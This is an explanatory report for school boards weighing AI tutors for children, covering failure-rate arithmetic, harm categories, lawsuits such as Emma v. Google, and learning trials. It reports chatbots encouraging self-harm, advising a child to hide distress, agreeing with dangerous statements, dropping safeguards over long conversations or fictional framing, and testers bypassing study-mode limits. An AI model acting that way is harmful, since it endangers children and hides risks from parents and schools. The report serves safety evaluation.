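# AI tutors for children: weighing everyday benefits against rare catastrophic failures

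## The decision and the terms it needs

An **AI tutor** is software that converses with a pupil to teach them. It runs on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Some tutors teach mainly one subject, while others are general chatbots with a study mode, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Schools deciding whether to supply one have to weigh the small benefit it may bring most pupils, such as help with fractions or essay plans, against the risk that, very rarely, it will take part in sexual abuse, encourage a child to self-harm, or miss signs that a child is in danger.

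Suppose a **vendor** (the company or charity that supplies a tutor to schools, often using another company's language model) offers a licence to a school district with 50,000 pupils. The vendor has reasonable evidence that most pupils who use the tutor will learn somewhat more than they would without it. Its staff have tested the tutor and seen no dangerous reply, but they cannot promise that there will never be one, and a single pupil may bear all of the harm if there is. The district's board can buy the tutor, refuse it, restrict it to older pupils or try it in a few schools first.

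### What pupils and schools already use

Refusing the licence would not leave the 50,000 pupils without AI. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 and found that 64% used chatbots and about three in ten used them every day. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, found that 67% had used a chatbot, including 58% of those aged 9 to 12. Chatbot use is also common outside the United States. According to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, which draws on the 2025 round of the PISA study of 15-year-olds, only 14% of pupils in the average member country never or almost never use chatbots for schoolwork, and about one in five use them almost daily.

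Few of these children are using something that a company built as a tutor. In Common Sense Media's *Schoolwork and Skills That Matter* (2026), 70% of American teenagers said they used AI for schoolwork. Of those, 68% used general tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini and 14% used a tutor such as Khanmigo, which works out at roughly one teenager in ten. (The organisation's other survey gives 38% for "AI-powered learning tools", but that category takes in AI features inside school apps, and it counts anyone who has ever tried one.)

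Schools provide AI tutors less often than pupils use chatbots. In *AI Diffusion Gaps*, Campos and Singleton (2026) surveyed 1,254 American school principals between December 2025 and February 2026. About one school in four had a licence or contract for an AI tutoring platform (76% had none). This figure is best treated as approximate because fewer than 2% of the principals they invited took part, although they weighted the answers to match the national mix of schools.

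### How a vendor builds a tutor

Vendors build an AI tutor from a language model, standing instructions, filters on what goes in and comes out, and some way of alerting an adult. Levonian and Henkel (2024), in *Safe Generative Chats in a WhatsApp Intelligent Tutoring System*, describe all of these parts in unusual detail for Rori, a maths tutor used over WhatsApp, mainly by low-income pupils in Sierra Leone, Liberia, Ghana and Rwanda. They gave Rori a short conversation about how practice builds ability. It used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date, but vendors still assemble tutors from the same kinds of parts.

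Standing instructions are text that the vendor writes and the software sends to the model along with the pupil's messages. The instructions for the tutor Rori moved the conversation through set phases, and each of Rori's messages ended with a question, which kept the pupil on the subject. The designers also ended the conversation after 8 turns in a classroom test and 10 in wider use, so that it had less chance to drift off topic.

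Two filters then checked every message in either direction. One was a list of unambiguous swear words. The other was a moderation model, a second AI system that scored each message from 0 to 1 in eleven categories, including self-harm and sexual content. A lower threshold for flagging a message catches more real danger but also interrupts more harmless conversations. Levonian and Henkel set their threshold after 17 educators and designers had tried to provoke bad behaviour in 57 conversations.

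If a message contained an ordinary insult, the software discarded it and asked the pupil to rephrase it more suitably. If a message involved self-harm, threats or sexual content involving minors, the software ended the conversation, told the pupil that a real person needed to look at it, and emailed an alert to a team.

Any of these parts can fail. The model may not follow its instructions, the filter may score a veiled remark about suicide near zero, or the email may arrive on a Friday night. In 8,755 conversations with Rori's pupils at home, the filter marked one message as high risk, and a check found violent language but no sign of self-harm. This record is partly reassuring, but it also means that the alert was never tested with a child in real danger.

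### Why no test can show a failure rate of zero

A language model writes its reply one word, or piece of a word, at a time rather than looking up a stored answer. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece based on the text so far, and the software usually picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. A reply of a few paragraphs involves hundreds of these picks, so the same question can get different answers, even when the same pupil asks it twice. The child's spelling, slang and earlier messages also shift the probabilities.

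A test covers only a sample of what a tutor might do. If a tutor gives a dangerous reply once in every 10,000 conversations, a tester who runs 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. More testing reduces the doubt but never removes it. Statisticians express the remaining doubt as an **upper bound**, the highest failure rate still compatible with the data at a stated confidence, usually 95%. After 1,000 conversations without a failure, the upper bound is about 3 in 1,000, because a tutor that failed that often would still have a 5% chance of completing all 1,000 without a failure. This bound holds only if the test conversations resemble those children will have and the vendor does not change the model afterwards.

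### Three forms of deployment

Rori is a *narrow subject tutor*. Pupils can type anything into it, but it covers only one topic, so its designers can treat any departure from that topic as something to correct.

A *general chatbot with a study mode* is built on software that will discuss almost anything. One example is ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026. As the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* explains, it is a bundle of settings, instructions, filters and interface features rather than a separate app or model. OpenAI switches the bundle on for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to someone aged 13 to 17. The features include study mode, which gives hints and questions instead of answers.

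Pupils can easily leave the tutoring and use the general chatbot instead. The Institute, which takes some of its funding from makers of products it assesses, ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Its testers could skip the tutoring by pressing a button marked "Show me the answer", and could get out of parent-set study hours by deleting a short prefix from the message box. Alerts to parents were also less consistent than a parent would expect. On more than a dozen new accounts with a linked parent, testers wrote openly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, and no alert came. Alerts came only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. These were consumer accounts, and a district's licence might bring different controls, which the district would have to check for itself.

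The third form is *AI answers built into a search engine* on a school device, which is easy to overlook because nobody buys it as a tutor. Three quarters of the children in Common Sense Media's census had used AI summaries in search results, more than had used chatbots. Of the children who used AI, 44% did so on a school computer or tablet. When Common Sense Media asked teenagers what they do first when stuck on schoolwork, 12% named a search with an AI summary and 10% named an AI app. A district that hands out laptops with an ordinary search engine may have deployed something close to a tutor without signing a contract for one.

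The district could block every AI tool it has not approved, as some districts do. Charlotte-Mecklenburg Schools in North Carolina allows only AI tools it has chosen and bans others, including ChatGPT, according to Pineapple Report's *New Data Shows More Districts Are Adopting AI*. But 44% of teenagers who use AI for schoolwork have run into a block on a school network or device, and 59% of those got around it by using their own device. The block moved these pupils' conversations to devices where the school has no filter and receives no alerts.

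### Rates, volume and severity

A **catastrophic failure** is an output or omission by the tutor that could contribute to a child's death, serious self-harm or sexual abuse. Omissions matter as much as outputs. A **missed disclosure** is a failure to recognise or pass on a child's statement of abuse, suicidal thinking or other danger, and it can happen even when the tutor is polite and keeps teaching the lesson.

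How many such failures a district should expect depends on the rate and on the number of conversations. If a tutor fails in one of every million conversations, then over 10 million conversations the expected number of failures is

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10.

The example district would reach 10 million conversations if each of its 50,000 pupils held 200 a year, about one per school day. Real use may be far lower. At 1 million conversations, the expected number of failures falls to one, and if failures are independent, there is a 37% chance of seeing none. A vendor serving a hundred such districts should still expect a hundred failures. So a superintendent can honestly report that the tutor has never failed even when the vendor knows that it fails regularly.

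One in a million sounds very safe, and this is where it helps to split the figure in two. Most conversations with a tutor carry no danger, whatever the tutor does. A **risky conversation** is one in which the child's words or situation make a catastrophic failure possible. The **conditional failure rate** is the share of risky conversations in which the tutor fails, and the **overall failure rate** is the share of all conversations in which it fails:

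overall failure rate = share of conversations that are risky × conditional failure rate.

If one conversation in 100,000 is risky and the tutor fails in a tenth of those, its overall failure rate is one in a million. The tutor almost never fails overall, yet it fails in one in ten of the conversations where failure could be fatal. A vendor could halve the overall rate without making any child safer by persuading pupils to do twice as many arithmetic drills.

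Rori's records allow the same calculation for a much milder kind of failure. Pupils wrote something that called for a correction in at least 67 of the 8,755 conversations. The filters caught 27 of these, and the model replied properly in 37 of the other 40. In the remaining 3, it ignored the remark or equivocated. The conditional failure rate was about 4.5% (3 in 67), and the overall rate was about 0.03% (3 in 8,755). Both rates assume that Levonian and Henkel found all the relevant conversations, but they looked closely only at those the moderation model scored at 0.1 or higher. For serious danger, the nearest figure comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute, whose testers found that ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals their prompts warranted. That is close to a conditional rate, but it gives no overall rate because the testers wrote the prompts themselves and did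 not measure how often children write such things.

Surveys give only a loose idea of how often they do. In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), 12% of teenagers had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. Common Sense Media found that 37% of the children who use AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. The two organisations asked different questions of different age groups, which may explain much of the gap. Both counted children, but the formula uses the number of conversations, and only a small part of those will involve danger. The surveys do show that children bring personal matters to software they also use for homework. A general chatbot invites this more than a fractions tutor does.

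Severity is separate from likelihood. A tutor that gets long division wrong once in fifty attempts has a likely but mild fault, which a teacher can correct the next morning. A tutor is unlikely to encourage a child to self-harm, but the harm may be irreversible. A vendor who reports that 99.9% of replies were "safe and accurate" has counted both kinds of failure together, so the board should ask what was in the remaining 0.1%.

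### Who decides what

Several parties share responsibility for these rates. The model's developer sets the model's default behaviour towards minors. OpenAI's published rules for users under 18, for example, bar the model from suggesting that it has feelings for them and from first-person sexual or violent roleplay. The developer also decides when to replace the model, which can suddenly change the failure rate. The vendor writes the standing instructions, sets the filter thresholds and chooses where alerts go. OpenAI is both developer and vendor for ChatGPT for Teens. The school picks the product, the year groups and the devices, and names the adult who answers alerts. Parents control what happens at home, and can set quiet hours and study hours on linked consumer accounts. Regulators set the minimum legal duties, which differ by party and country.

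No one in this chain has all the relevant information. The developer may have logs of many millions of conversations without knowing that a particular child has just lost a parent, while the child's teacher knows about the death but has never seen the filter's thresholds. Many schools have not settled even their own part. In Campos and Singleton's survey, 58% of principals reported that no written policy on generative AI was in place.

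The hardest part for the example district's board is naming a **tolerable rate**, the highest rate of catastrophic failure that a school or regulator will accept in return for the benefit. No test can show a rate of zero, so a board that considers no rate tolerable has to refuse every tutor, and a board that buys one has accepted some rate, whether or not it wrote the number down. If the board follows **ALARP** ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a principle from British safety law, the district and the vendor must keep reducing the risk even below the tolerable rate, until further reduction would cost grossly more than it gains. They would still have to make a cheap fix, such as paying someone to read alerts at weekends. The board also needs a **stopping rule**, a limit set in advance at which it will suspend the tutor, so that it doesn't have to argue about the limit in the weeks after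 a child has been harmed.

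## Defining which failures count as catastrophic

A stopping rule works only if the people who apply it agree on which failures count. Everyone on the example district's board would call it catastrophic if a tutor urged a child towards suicide, but they might well disagree about a tutor that praised a pupil for skipping lunch, or one that drew a sexualised picture when a pupil asked for a book cover.

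Existing lists of harms overlap but differ, so the board has to settle on its own. Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, a 2026 safety assessment of the AI features in Google's search engine, lists five "Red Line" harms: suicide and self-harm, sexual exploitation and faked media, beliefs that have lost touch with reality, disordered eating, and access to dangerous substances. New York's new law goes further and also forbids companion chatbots to flatter children or encourage them to keep secrets, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026).

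### A working list

The list below sorts failures by how quickly they could cause a child grave harm, because that determines whether an adult has time to step in. An *acute* failure could cause such harm through a single reply or a single failure to reply, possibly within hours. A *cumulative* failure usually causes it through repetition, over days or weeks. Both count as catastrophic. The lower categories are *serious* faults, which should never reach a child but have no realistic path to grave harm, and *ordinary* faults, which are defects in the teaching.

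| Failure | What it covers | Severity class |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging self-harm or suicide | Urging it, approving of it, or helping a child prepare for it | Acute |
| Sexual or grooming content | Sexual talk or roleplay with a child, or sexual images of a real child | Acute |
| Dangerous instructions | Information that would help a child badly injure someone, or make sexual fakes of a classmate | Acute |
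| Reinforcing delusions | Treating a child's false and frightening beliefs as real | Cumulative, or acute if the child may soon act on them |
| Reinforcing disordered eating | Approving of extreme dieting or purging | Cumulative, or acute if the child is already physically ill |
| Missed disclosure | Failing to recognise or pass on a child's statement of danger | The class of the danger disclosed |

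Contributing to disordered eating counts as a catastrophic failure because eating disorders can kill. Common Sense Media puts American deaths from them at about 10,200 a year. One careless remark about calories is unlikely to cause a death, but the same remark repeated every evening for a month might contribute to one. Advice to hide a problem from adults should move any cumulative failure up to the acute category, since it keeps the problem from people who would otherwise have noticed it.

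For missed disclosures, the board can start from schools' reporting rules. Levonian and Henkel point out that most school systems already have written rules on which statements by pupils a teacher must report, and to whom. The tutor should pass on any statement that a teacher would have to report.

Some cases will still be hard to classify. When Common Sense Media's testers used an account set up for an 11-year-old to propose a game of Never Have I Ever, Google's AI Overview (the summary above the search results) joined in with replies that described strip poker and one-night stands as its own experiences. It made no approach to the child. But if a member of staff had typed the same words to an 11-year-old, the school would open a child-protection inquiry. That is a good reason to class the reply as acute.

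Drug cases are harder to classify, and the board might reasonably disagree with Common Sense Media about them. Google's AI Mode, the conversational part of its search engine, congratulated a tester who announced a celebration with cannabis. That is a serious fault, but it is unlikely to lead to death or abuse. Another tester described what amounted to acute withdrawal and got only a list of links. That response missed a disclosure of a medical danger, so it should count as catastrophic.

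### Keeping wrong answers apart

Ordinary failures include confusing 2πr with πr² (Levonian and Henkel's example), naming the wrong singer at the top of the charts, and writing a pupil's whole essay, as AI Mode did for every humanities assignment that Common Sense Media's testers gave it. These failures matter a good deal because they reduce the benefit people buy a tutor for. They should be counted separately from catastrophic ones, because a combined score would hide the few replies that matter most. For this reason, Common Sense Media does not average its results, and it gives its lowest rating to any product in which a severe harm recurs at a meaningful rate, however well the product does elsewhere.

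But accuracy alone doesn't determine which failures are catastrophic. Both of Google's search features sometimes sent testers to an eating-disorder helpline that has been out of service since 2023. This is a factual error, like naming the wrong singer, but it could be catastrophic for a child who has finally decided to call someone.

### Three ways a reply goes wrong

The classes describe the consequences of a bad reply, but a vendor also needs to know what causes one. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three mechanisms, which other researchers have since applied to an AI tutor.

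In the *instigator effect*, the system itself produces the harmful content. Dinan and colleagues also call this the Tay effect, after a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in March 2016 because of its offensive language. What counts as harmful depends partly on the audience. One of their examples is a chatbot that announced that Santa Claus was dead.

In the *yea-sayer effect*, the user introduces something harmful and the system agrees or fails to object. It is also called the ELIZA effect, after an early chatbot that turned people's own words back on them without understanding them. In more recent tests by Common Sense Media, AI Overview replied "grindset locked in!" when a tester boasted of going three days without sleep, which can be a sign of mania.

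In the *impostor effect*, the system gives unsafe advice when the user needs an expert. Dinan and colleagues give an example from an earlier study of voice assistants, in which a participant told Apple's Siri about taking a strong painkiller and asked how much alcohol would be safe that evening. Siri set an alarm for ten o'clock. The participant concluded that drinking was fine until it rang, a mistake that could have been fatal.

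These failures need different remedies. Better training data can reduce instigation, but in one experiment that Dinan and colleagues describe, a model trained on filtered text produced less offensive language and still answered abusive messages badly. To avoid yea-saying or bad advice, a system has to recognise that the situation is dangerous. The words "I agree with you!" are harmless on their own, so a filter that scores each message separately will let them through, whatever the child has just written. *SafetyKit* (2022), a later version of the same work, found that the available automatic checks for the three effects could estimate how safe one system was relative to another, but had several shortcomings.

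Levonian and Henkel looked for all three mechanisms in the maths tutor Rori. They found only yea-saying, in the three conversations where the model failed to correct a pupil. They credit the filters on pupils' messages with preventing instigation, and the tightly scripted conversation with preventing bad advice. A general chatbot has no such script, so there is little reason to expect the same result from one.

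Missed disclosures don't fit this scheme well, because the system may produce nothing harmful. When a tester told AI Mode about feeling like a burden to the family, it gave no reply, only a list of links, some to forums where people discuss suicidal thoughts. A vendor who searches the logs only for harmful replies would miss this failure. Dinan and colleagues would probably classify it under the impostor effect, which covers poor responses in emergencies, even though the system did not impersonate an expert.

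### Failures that build up

A language model predicts each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. Once it has gone along with a bleak or false idea, it can become more likely to go a little further. Each step may look tolerable by itself. A reviewer might be appalled by the final message alone, yet struggle to say where the conversation went wrong after reading it from the beginning.

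Common Sense Media's testers saw something like this. After a series of searches about sexual fakes and the harm they do to young people, both of Google's search features dropped their safeguards and gave practical advice on making fakes. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* describes a similar change in Nomi, a companion chatbot that gradually yielded over ten exchanges until it said it would no longer defend feminism. There is fairly good evidence that this can happen, but little evidence of how often. Neither test measured its frequency in long conversations with children, and none of the products tested is a tutor.

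A long conversation can also make software safer. AI Overview handles each search separately, while AI Mode keeps track of earlier ones. When a tester who had been searching for extreme ways to lose weight mentioned a mark on one hand, AI Overview suggested skin conditions. AI Mode recognised the mark as a sign of an eating disorder, linked it to the earlier searches and urged emergency care. Wiping the memory after every question would therefore remove one risk of long conversations but make the software more likely to miss warning signs like this.

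How the software responds after it detects a crisis may matter more. Google's separate Gemini chatbot tries to hand the user over to a person and often refuses to continue a harmful topic. AI Mode does not regularly do either, so a child can read the hotline number and keep typing.

### From a reply to an injury

Several things have to happen before a bad reply leads to an injury. The child must read the reply and either believe it or take it as permission. The reply must then change what the child intends to do, or persuade the child to tell nobody. Finally, the child must act without an adult interrupting in time. A parent who comes home early or a friend who tells a teacher can prevent the injury.

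People dispute nearly every causal link between a chatbot and harm to a child. A child who was already ill might have come to harm anyway. Distress may also drive heavy chatbot use, in which case people may blame the chatbot for an illness that came first. A company can argue that a search engine or a library would have supplied the same information, or that the child worked around the safeguards. When a chatbot misses a child's disclosure, people can dispute whether anybody would have acted on an alert, which depends on the school as much as on the software.

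The board doesn't have to decide these questions, as a court would before awarding damages, because it defined a catastrophic failure as something that *could* contribute to grave harm. Staff can classify a transcript by reading it, even if the child was fine the next day. This also gives them many more cases to learn from, since most dangerous replies will probably end in no injury.

### Emma v. Google

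In November 2026 the parents of a 13-year-old girl in Charlotte, North Carolina, sued Google in California. The New Indian Express' *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026), a report from the AFP news agency, calls it the first known case accusing Google of negligence over AI on Chromebooks, the cheap laptops that many schools hand out. The girl, called Emma in the court papers, was using AI Mode on her school Chromebook. AI Mode was neither a tutor nor a chatbot the school had chosen. The school had blocked ChatGPT and the Gemini app, but Google Search remained open.

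The best-supported filing date is Monday 2 November. Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026), a summary of the complaint, gives that date and a case number in Santa Clara County Superior Court, and AFP also reports Monday. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), the case page of the family's lawyers, gives 4 November, the day they announced the suit. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that the case moved to federal court on a Wednesday, probably 4 November, which may explain why the dates differ.

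This account comes from Emma's family, and no court has ruled on it. Emma was a straight-A pupil with no history of mental illness. AI Mode first appeared when she ran an ordinary search. She began using it heavily in December 2025, the month Google released its Gemini 3 Flash model, and by March 2026 she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it, often late into the night. Her parents allege that it convinced her she had several major psychological disorders, gave her information when she asked about ways to end her life, and advised her on hiding her distress and self-harm from family and friends. On 13 February she began a Google document titled "Funeral", and she returned to it over the next month with the chatbot's help. At one point she asked the chatbot how to stop what she called her addiction to asking AI questions.

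On 17 March, 32 days after Emma began the document, a separate program that the school used for monitoring flagged it and sent a crisis alert. According to Slashdot's *Parents Sue Google Over AI Safety Risks On School Chromebooks* (2026), which reproduces part of a New York Times report, the school then warned her parents that she was in imminent danger. Her lawyers, however, say that the monitoring program was misconfigured and that the warning came from a counsellor who had left the school nine months earlier but still received its alerts. Emma's mother, who was away from home, logged into the school account and watched her daughter writing a suicide note. Her father intervened. They took Emma for an emergency psychiatric evaluation, and she now has therapy every week.

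If the allegations are true, the case involved two of Dinan and colleagues' mechanisms. The software would have been acting as an impostor when it diagnosed the child and as a yea-sayer when it helped with her funeral plans. Its advice to hide her distress would make this an acute failure, even though it took months to develop. The case would also include a missed disclosure, since the family says none of Google's products ever raised an alert.

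Google's spokesman, José Castañeda, told AFP that the company was reviewing the claims and took them very seriously. Google says AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm and against attempts to get round them. Castañeda also said that Google had worked with medical professionals and academics, and had built into its AI features the hotline notices that Search has shown for years (Syzov, 2026, a Ukrainian translation of Bloomberg's report). Andrew Liddell, one of the family's lawyers, replied that Emma could keep going back "over and over". Both statements may be true, because a user can continue the conversation after AI Mode shows a hotline number.

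The lawyers also allege that Google's leaders knew the new model was dangerous and rushed it out. They cite tests by KORA, a non-profit research group, in which Gemini 3 Flash handled teenage mental health issues appropriately 7% of the time. Common Sense Media, which tested AI Mode some months later, got a hotline or medical referral for 96% of its prompts about suicidal thoughts. The two results need not conflict, because KORA tested a model while Common Sense Media tested a finished product, and a referral is only one part of an appropriate reply. Neither figure predicts much about a child who writes thousands of messages a month.

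The family's account of what caused Emma's illness relies heavily on timing: she was well, began using AI Mode heavily, and then became ill. Google could reply that she used the chatbot more and more because she was already becoming ill. The full chat records might help settle this, since they would show who raised each subject first and how the replies changed, but they are not public. The lawyers allege that Google withholds such records from schools and parents, although adults with ordinary accounts can read their own.

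The claim about the missing alert looks stronger than the claim that AI Mode made Emma ill. Her parents acted at once when a warning did reach them, so they might well have acted on an earlier one from AI Mode.

On 1 December several law firms filed a class action in Texas to make Google disable the AI features in its education products, according to Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026). The suit bears on what a district can control. In the same week, Google announced that it would turn off its AI tools for schools by default, but it still offers schools no way to remove AI from Search alone. An executive explained that AI and Search are "deeply integrated".

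### Other lawsuits and press reports

Most of the other well-known cases involve general chatbots. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that he ended his life using advice from ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork. In a November 2025 filing, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. It argued that his suicidal thoughts began before he used the product, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. A vendor could count those referrals as successes, but the district would want to see the other replies.

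Eight American states sued OpenAI in eight separate courts on 14 October 2026. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), from the newsletter Platformer, lists them as Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their attorneys general allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable (a "yea-sayer", in Dinan and colleagues' terms) so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and pointed to its protections for teenagers. The suits rest on consumer protection law. They concern adults as well as children and cover much more than schoolwork.

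Clear cases of instigation are rarer. In November 2024, CBS News reported that Google's Gemini, also a general chatbot, had answered a 29-year-old graduate student's homework question with a tirade that ended by telling him to die. Nothing in the exchange seems to have prompted it. Google called the reply nonsensical and said it violated company policies. The student could show the message to his sister and then to a reporter, but a depressed 14-year-old might have told nobody, so the reply counts as acute.

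Products sold as study aids have failed too. Forbes reported in May 2025 that its journalists had obtained dangerous drug instructions and extreme dieting advice from AI study apps. In at least one case, the app refused at first but answered after the journalist invented a fictional setting. The journalists, however, were adults trying to make the apps fail.

The last case involved Adobe Express for Education, a school design program that can generate images but doesn't tutor. ClassCloud, an AI company with a newsletter for schools, relays a report on it by the Californian news outlets LAist and CalMatters. A fourth-grade class, whose pupils are usually nine or ten, had to make a cover for a Pippi Longstocking book. When one pupil described the character, the program produced sexualised pictures. Other parents said they got similar results on school Chromebooks, which suggests that it wasn't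 an isolated error. Adobe reportedly fixed the fault within a day. On the working list this is a serious fault, since the pictures showed no real child and nobody was drawing the pupil into sexual talk. A district could also defend putting sexual images of any kind in the acute class, provided that it decided to do so beforehand.

### What a list of incidents can establish

One well-documented incident proves that a failure is possible and can show which part failed. If the family's account is accurate, Emma's case points to AI Mode's missing alert and an out-of-date contact in a monitoring program. A district could check its own alert addresses now, without waiting for a verdict.

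Incidents cannot supply a rate, for two reasons. The number of conversations is missing, and so is the share of failures that ever come to light. Emma's case might have stayed hidden if she had kept her plans out of a document that the school's software could read. The arithmetic is simple:

failure rate = known failures ÷ (share of failures that come to light × number of conversations).

Suppose the press has reported five failures of an AI tutor. If every failure is reported and children have had 10 billion conversations with it, the rate is one failure in 2 billion conversations. If only one failure in a hundred is reported and children have had 100 million conversations, the rate is one in 200,000. The same five reports are consistent with both rates, though the second is 10,000 times the first.

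Comparing products by their incidents is just as risky. No child's injury in the cases above involved a narrow subject tutor. Such tutors may be safer, which is plausible given Rori's script and filters, but far fewer pupils use them than general chatbots, so they would produce fewer incidents even if they were equally dangerous. A rising number of lawsuits doesn't show that a product is getting worse either, because the number also depends on how many people use it and how many lawyers take such cases. The product may even have improved. KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, like Google, have changed their mental health safeguards as the suits have grown, so an old incident may involve software that no child can use any more.

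The board should choose the unit for counting failures, such as the child or the conversation, before it sees any figures. Otherwise a vendor could pick whichever unit makes the rate look smaller. Emma's exchanges with AI Mode, for example, ran for months. They are one alleged failure if the board counts children, but might be dozens if it counts conversations, depending on when the software starts a new one.

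We can calculate a failure rate for Rori only because its records include the number of conversations. Google publishes no safety figures by age for the AI features in its search engine, so nobody outside the company can calculate a similar rate for AI Mode. The district should ask any vendor both how many failures its staff have found and how many conversations with children they examined to find them.

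## Measuring the benefit against the real alternative

The board has to weigh a tutor's failures against what it teaches, and two of the main school trials of 2026 found very different gains. In Sierra Leone, pupils who used Google's Gemini in maths lessons gained about a quarter of a standard deviation in eight weeks. In Tennessee, pupils who used Khan Academy with its AI tutor gained less than a third of that in a whole school year, and most of the gain probably came from the exercises. The trials tested different tutors and also compared them with different alternatives.

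### What a standard deviation means to a parent

A standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores spread around the average. On most tests, about two thirds of pupils score within one standard deviation of the average. If a year group averages 60 marks with a standard deviation of 15, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations is about 4 marks, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the year group past about one classmate in ten. A gain of 0.07 is about 1 mark, enough to move the same pupil past about three in a hundred. These gains are averages, so a particular child may gain more, or nothing.

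Researchers often convert such figures into months of learning, which sound clearer but are easy to misread. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that a non-profit group equated 0.11 standard deviations on an Arizona maths test with three extra months. On that scale, the gain in Sierra Leone would equal about seven months. Google put it at 1.2 to 1.7 years because it compared the gain with the slower progress typical of pupils in low- and middle-income countries. A parent would do better to ask for marks or percentiles.

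### Gemini in Sierra Leone

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils aged 13 or over in 12 schools. The researchers randomly chose half of the 48 maths classes to use Gemini's Guided Learning mode, which mostly asks guiding questions, in two of the four weekly lessons. In those lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked on it in pairs with a shared device, and the class then discussed it. The other classes had ordinary lessons.

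About 69% of pupils used the tutor for at least the 12 hours that the researchers had requested, and the average was about 15 hours. The gain was 0.258 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be close to nothing or nearly twice the estimate. Google helped to run this trial of its own product, so it is reassuring that an outside firm wrote and ran the tests.

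Stronger pupils gained most. In the researchers' model, a pupil who started one standard deviation above the average would gain about 0.45, and one who started the same distance below it only about 0.05. Eighth-grade classes with Gemini gained about 0.35, while seventh-grade classes with it did slightly worse than those without. Only 16 of the classes were in seventh grade, so the difference may not hold elsewhere, but a district that plans to start with younger pupils should take it seriously.

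Besides the software, these pupils had teachers with a day's training and a monitor at each school who charged the devices and fixed faults. Sharing a screen with a classmate while the teacher walks around gives a child little privacy to raise suicidal thoughts. If the district lets pupils use a tutor alone in their bedrooms, it can't assume the same benefit, and the risk is probably higher.

### Khanmigo in Tennessee

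In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied pupils who were behind in maths. In each of 18 middle schools in one district, they randomly chose one or two of the three year groups to use Khan Academy's exercises in daily remedial sessions. Those pupils could open Khanmigo, an AI tutor that gives hints instead of answers, with one click. The other year groups kept their usual sessions, which in 14 of the 18 schools already included some practice software.

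Over two school years, pupils in the chosen year groups gained about 0.06 standard deviations a year, rising to about 0.08 in the second year. Those averages include pupils who left the sessions because they had caught up. For a pupil who took part throughout the second year, the implied gain was 0.14. Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, prefers to start from the 0.14 figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. That is a fair estimate for pupils who keep attending, but the board is buying for all pupils and should start from the lower averages.

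Nearly every pupil tried Khanmigo, but the median pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a maths question or a step of reasoning. Most of the others were bare answers, clicks on suggested prompts, or replies such as "idk". When Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically in January 2026, pupils' use of it did not detectably change.

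The gain per hour of practice was about 0.007 standard deviations. Earlier research on Khan Academy without AI had found 0.005 on average and 0.009 in the classrooms that used it best. Comparing separate studies can't prove that Khanmigo added nothing, but the test scores could be explained without any benefit from it. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested the AI's contribution more directly, in an experiment with maths practice software. Pupils with AI help were more likely to correct a mistake on their next attempt. On a later test, the gains were only marginally significant and appeared mostly on material from one exercise the pupils had practised.

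Ordinary practice software cannot hold a sexual conversation with a child or encourage self-harm, so if exercises alone would teach pupils as much, the chatbot adds risk without adding learning. The district could instead put its effort into supervising the exercises better. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal tried this with Khan Academy in 83 Indian schools and reported large gains in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*.

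### Other trials, including one with a loss

The most alarming result comes from the University of Maryland, where nearly all the students are adults. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned some of 30 instructors to add an AI tutor to their courses, which had 2,379 students. When sections of the same course were compared, the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, roughly a drop from the middle of the class to the 36th percentile. Across all courses the drop was 0.29, with weaker statistical support. Participation in online course activities fell by 0.90 standard deviations. The estimated grade losses were more than twice as large among students who were the first in their family to attend university.

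The tutor alone is unlikely to have caused this loss. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students who had access ever used it. If it harmed only them, each would have had to lose nearly two standard deviations to produce the average loss of 0.29, enough to move a middling student to the bottom 3% of the class. The instructors may have taught differently once they had the tool, or chance differences among 30 instructors may explain much of the gap. Only two instructors ended the term with the software set to guide students towards answers. The trial is therefore weak evidence about how a hint-giving tutor would affect 12-year-olds, but it is a good reason to monitor pupils' other work after a launch.

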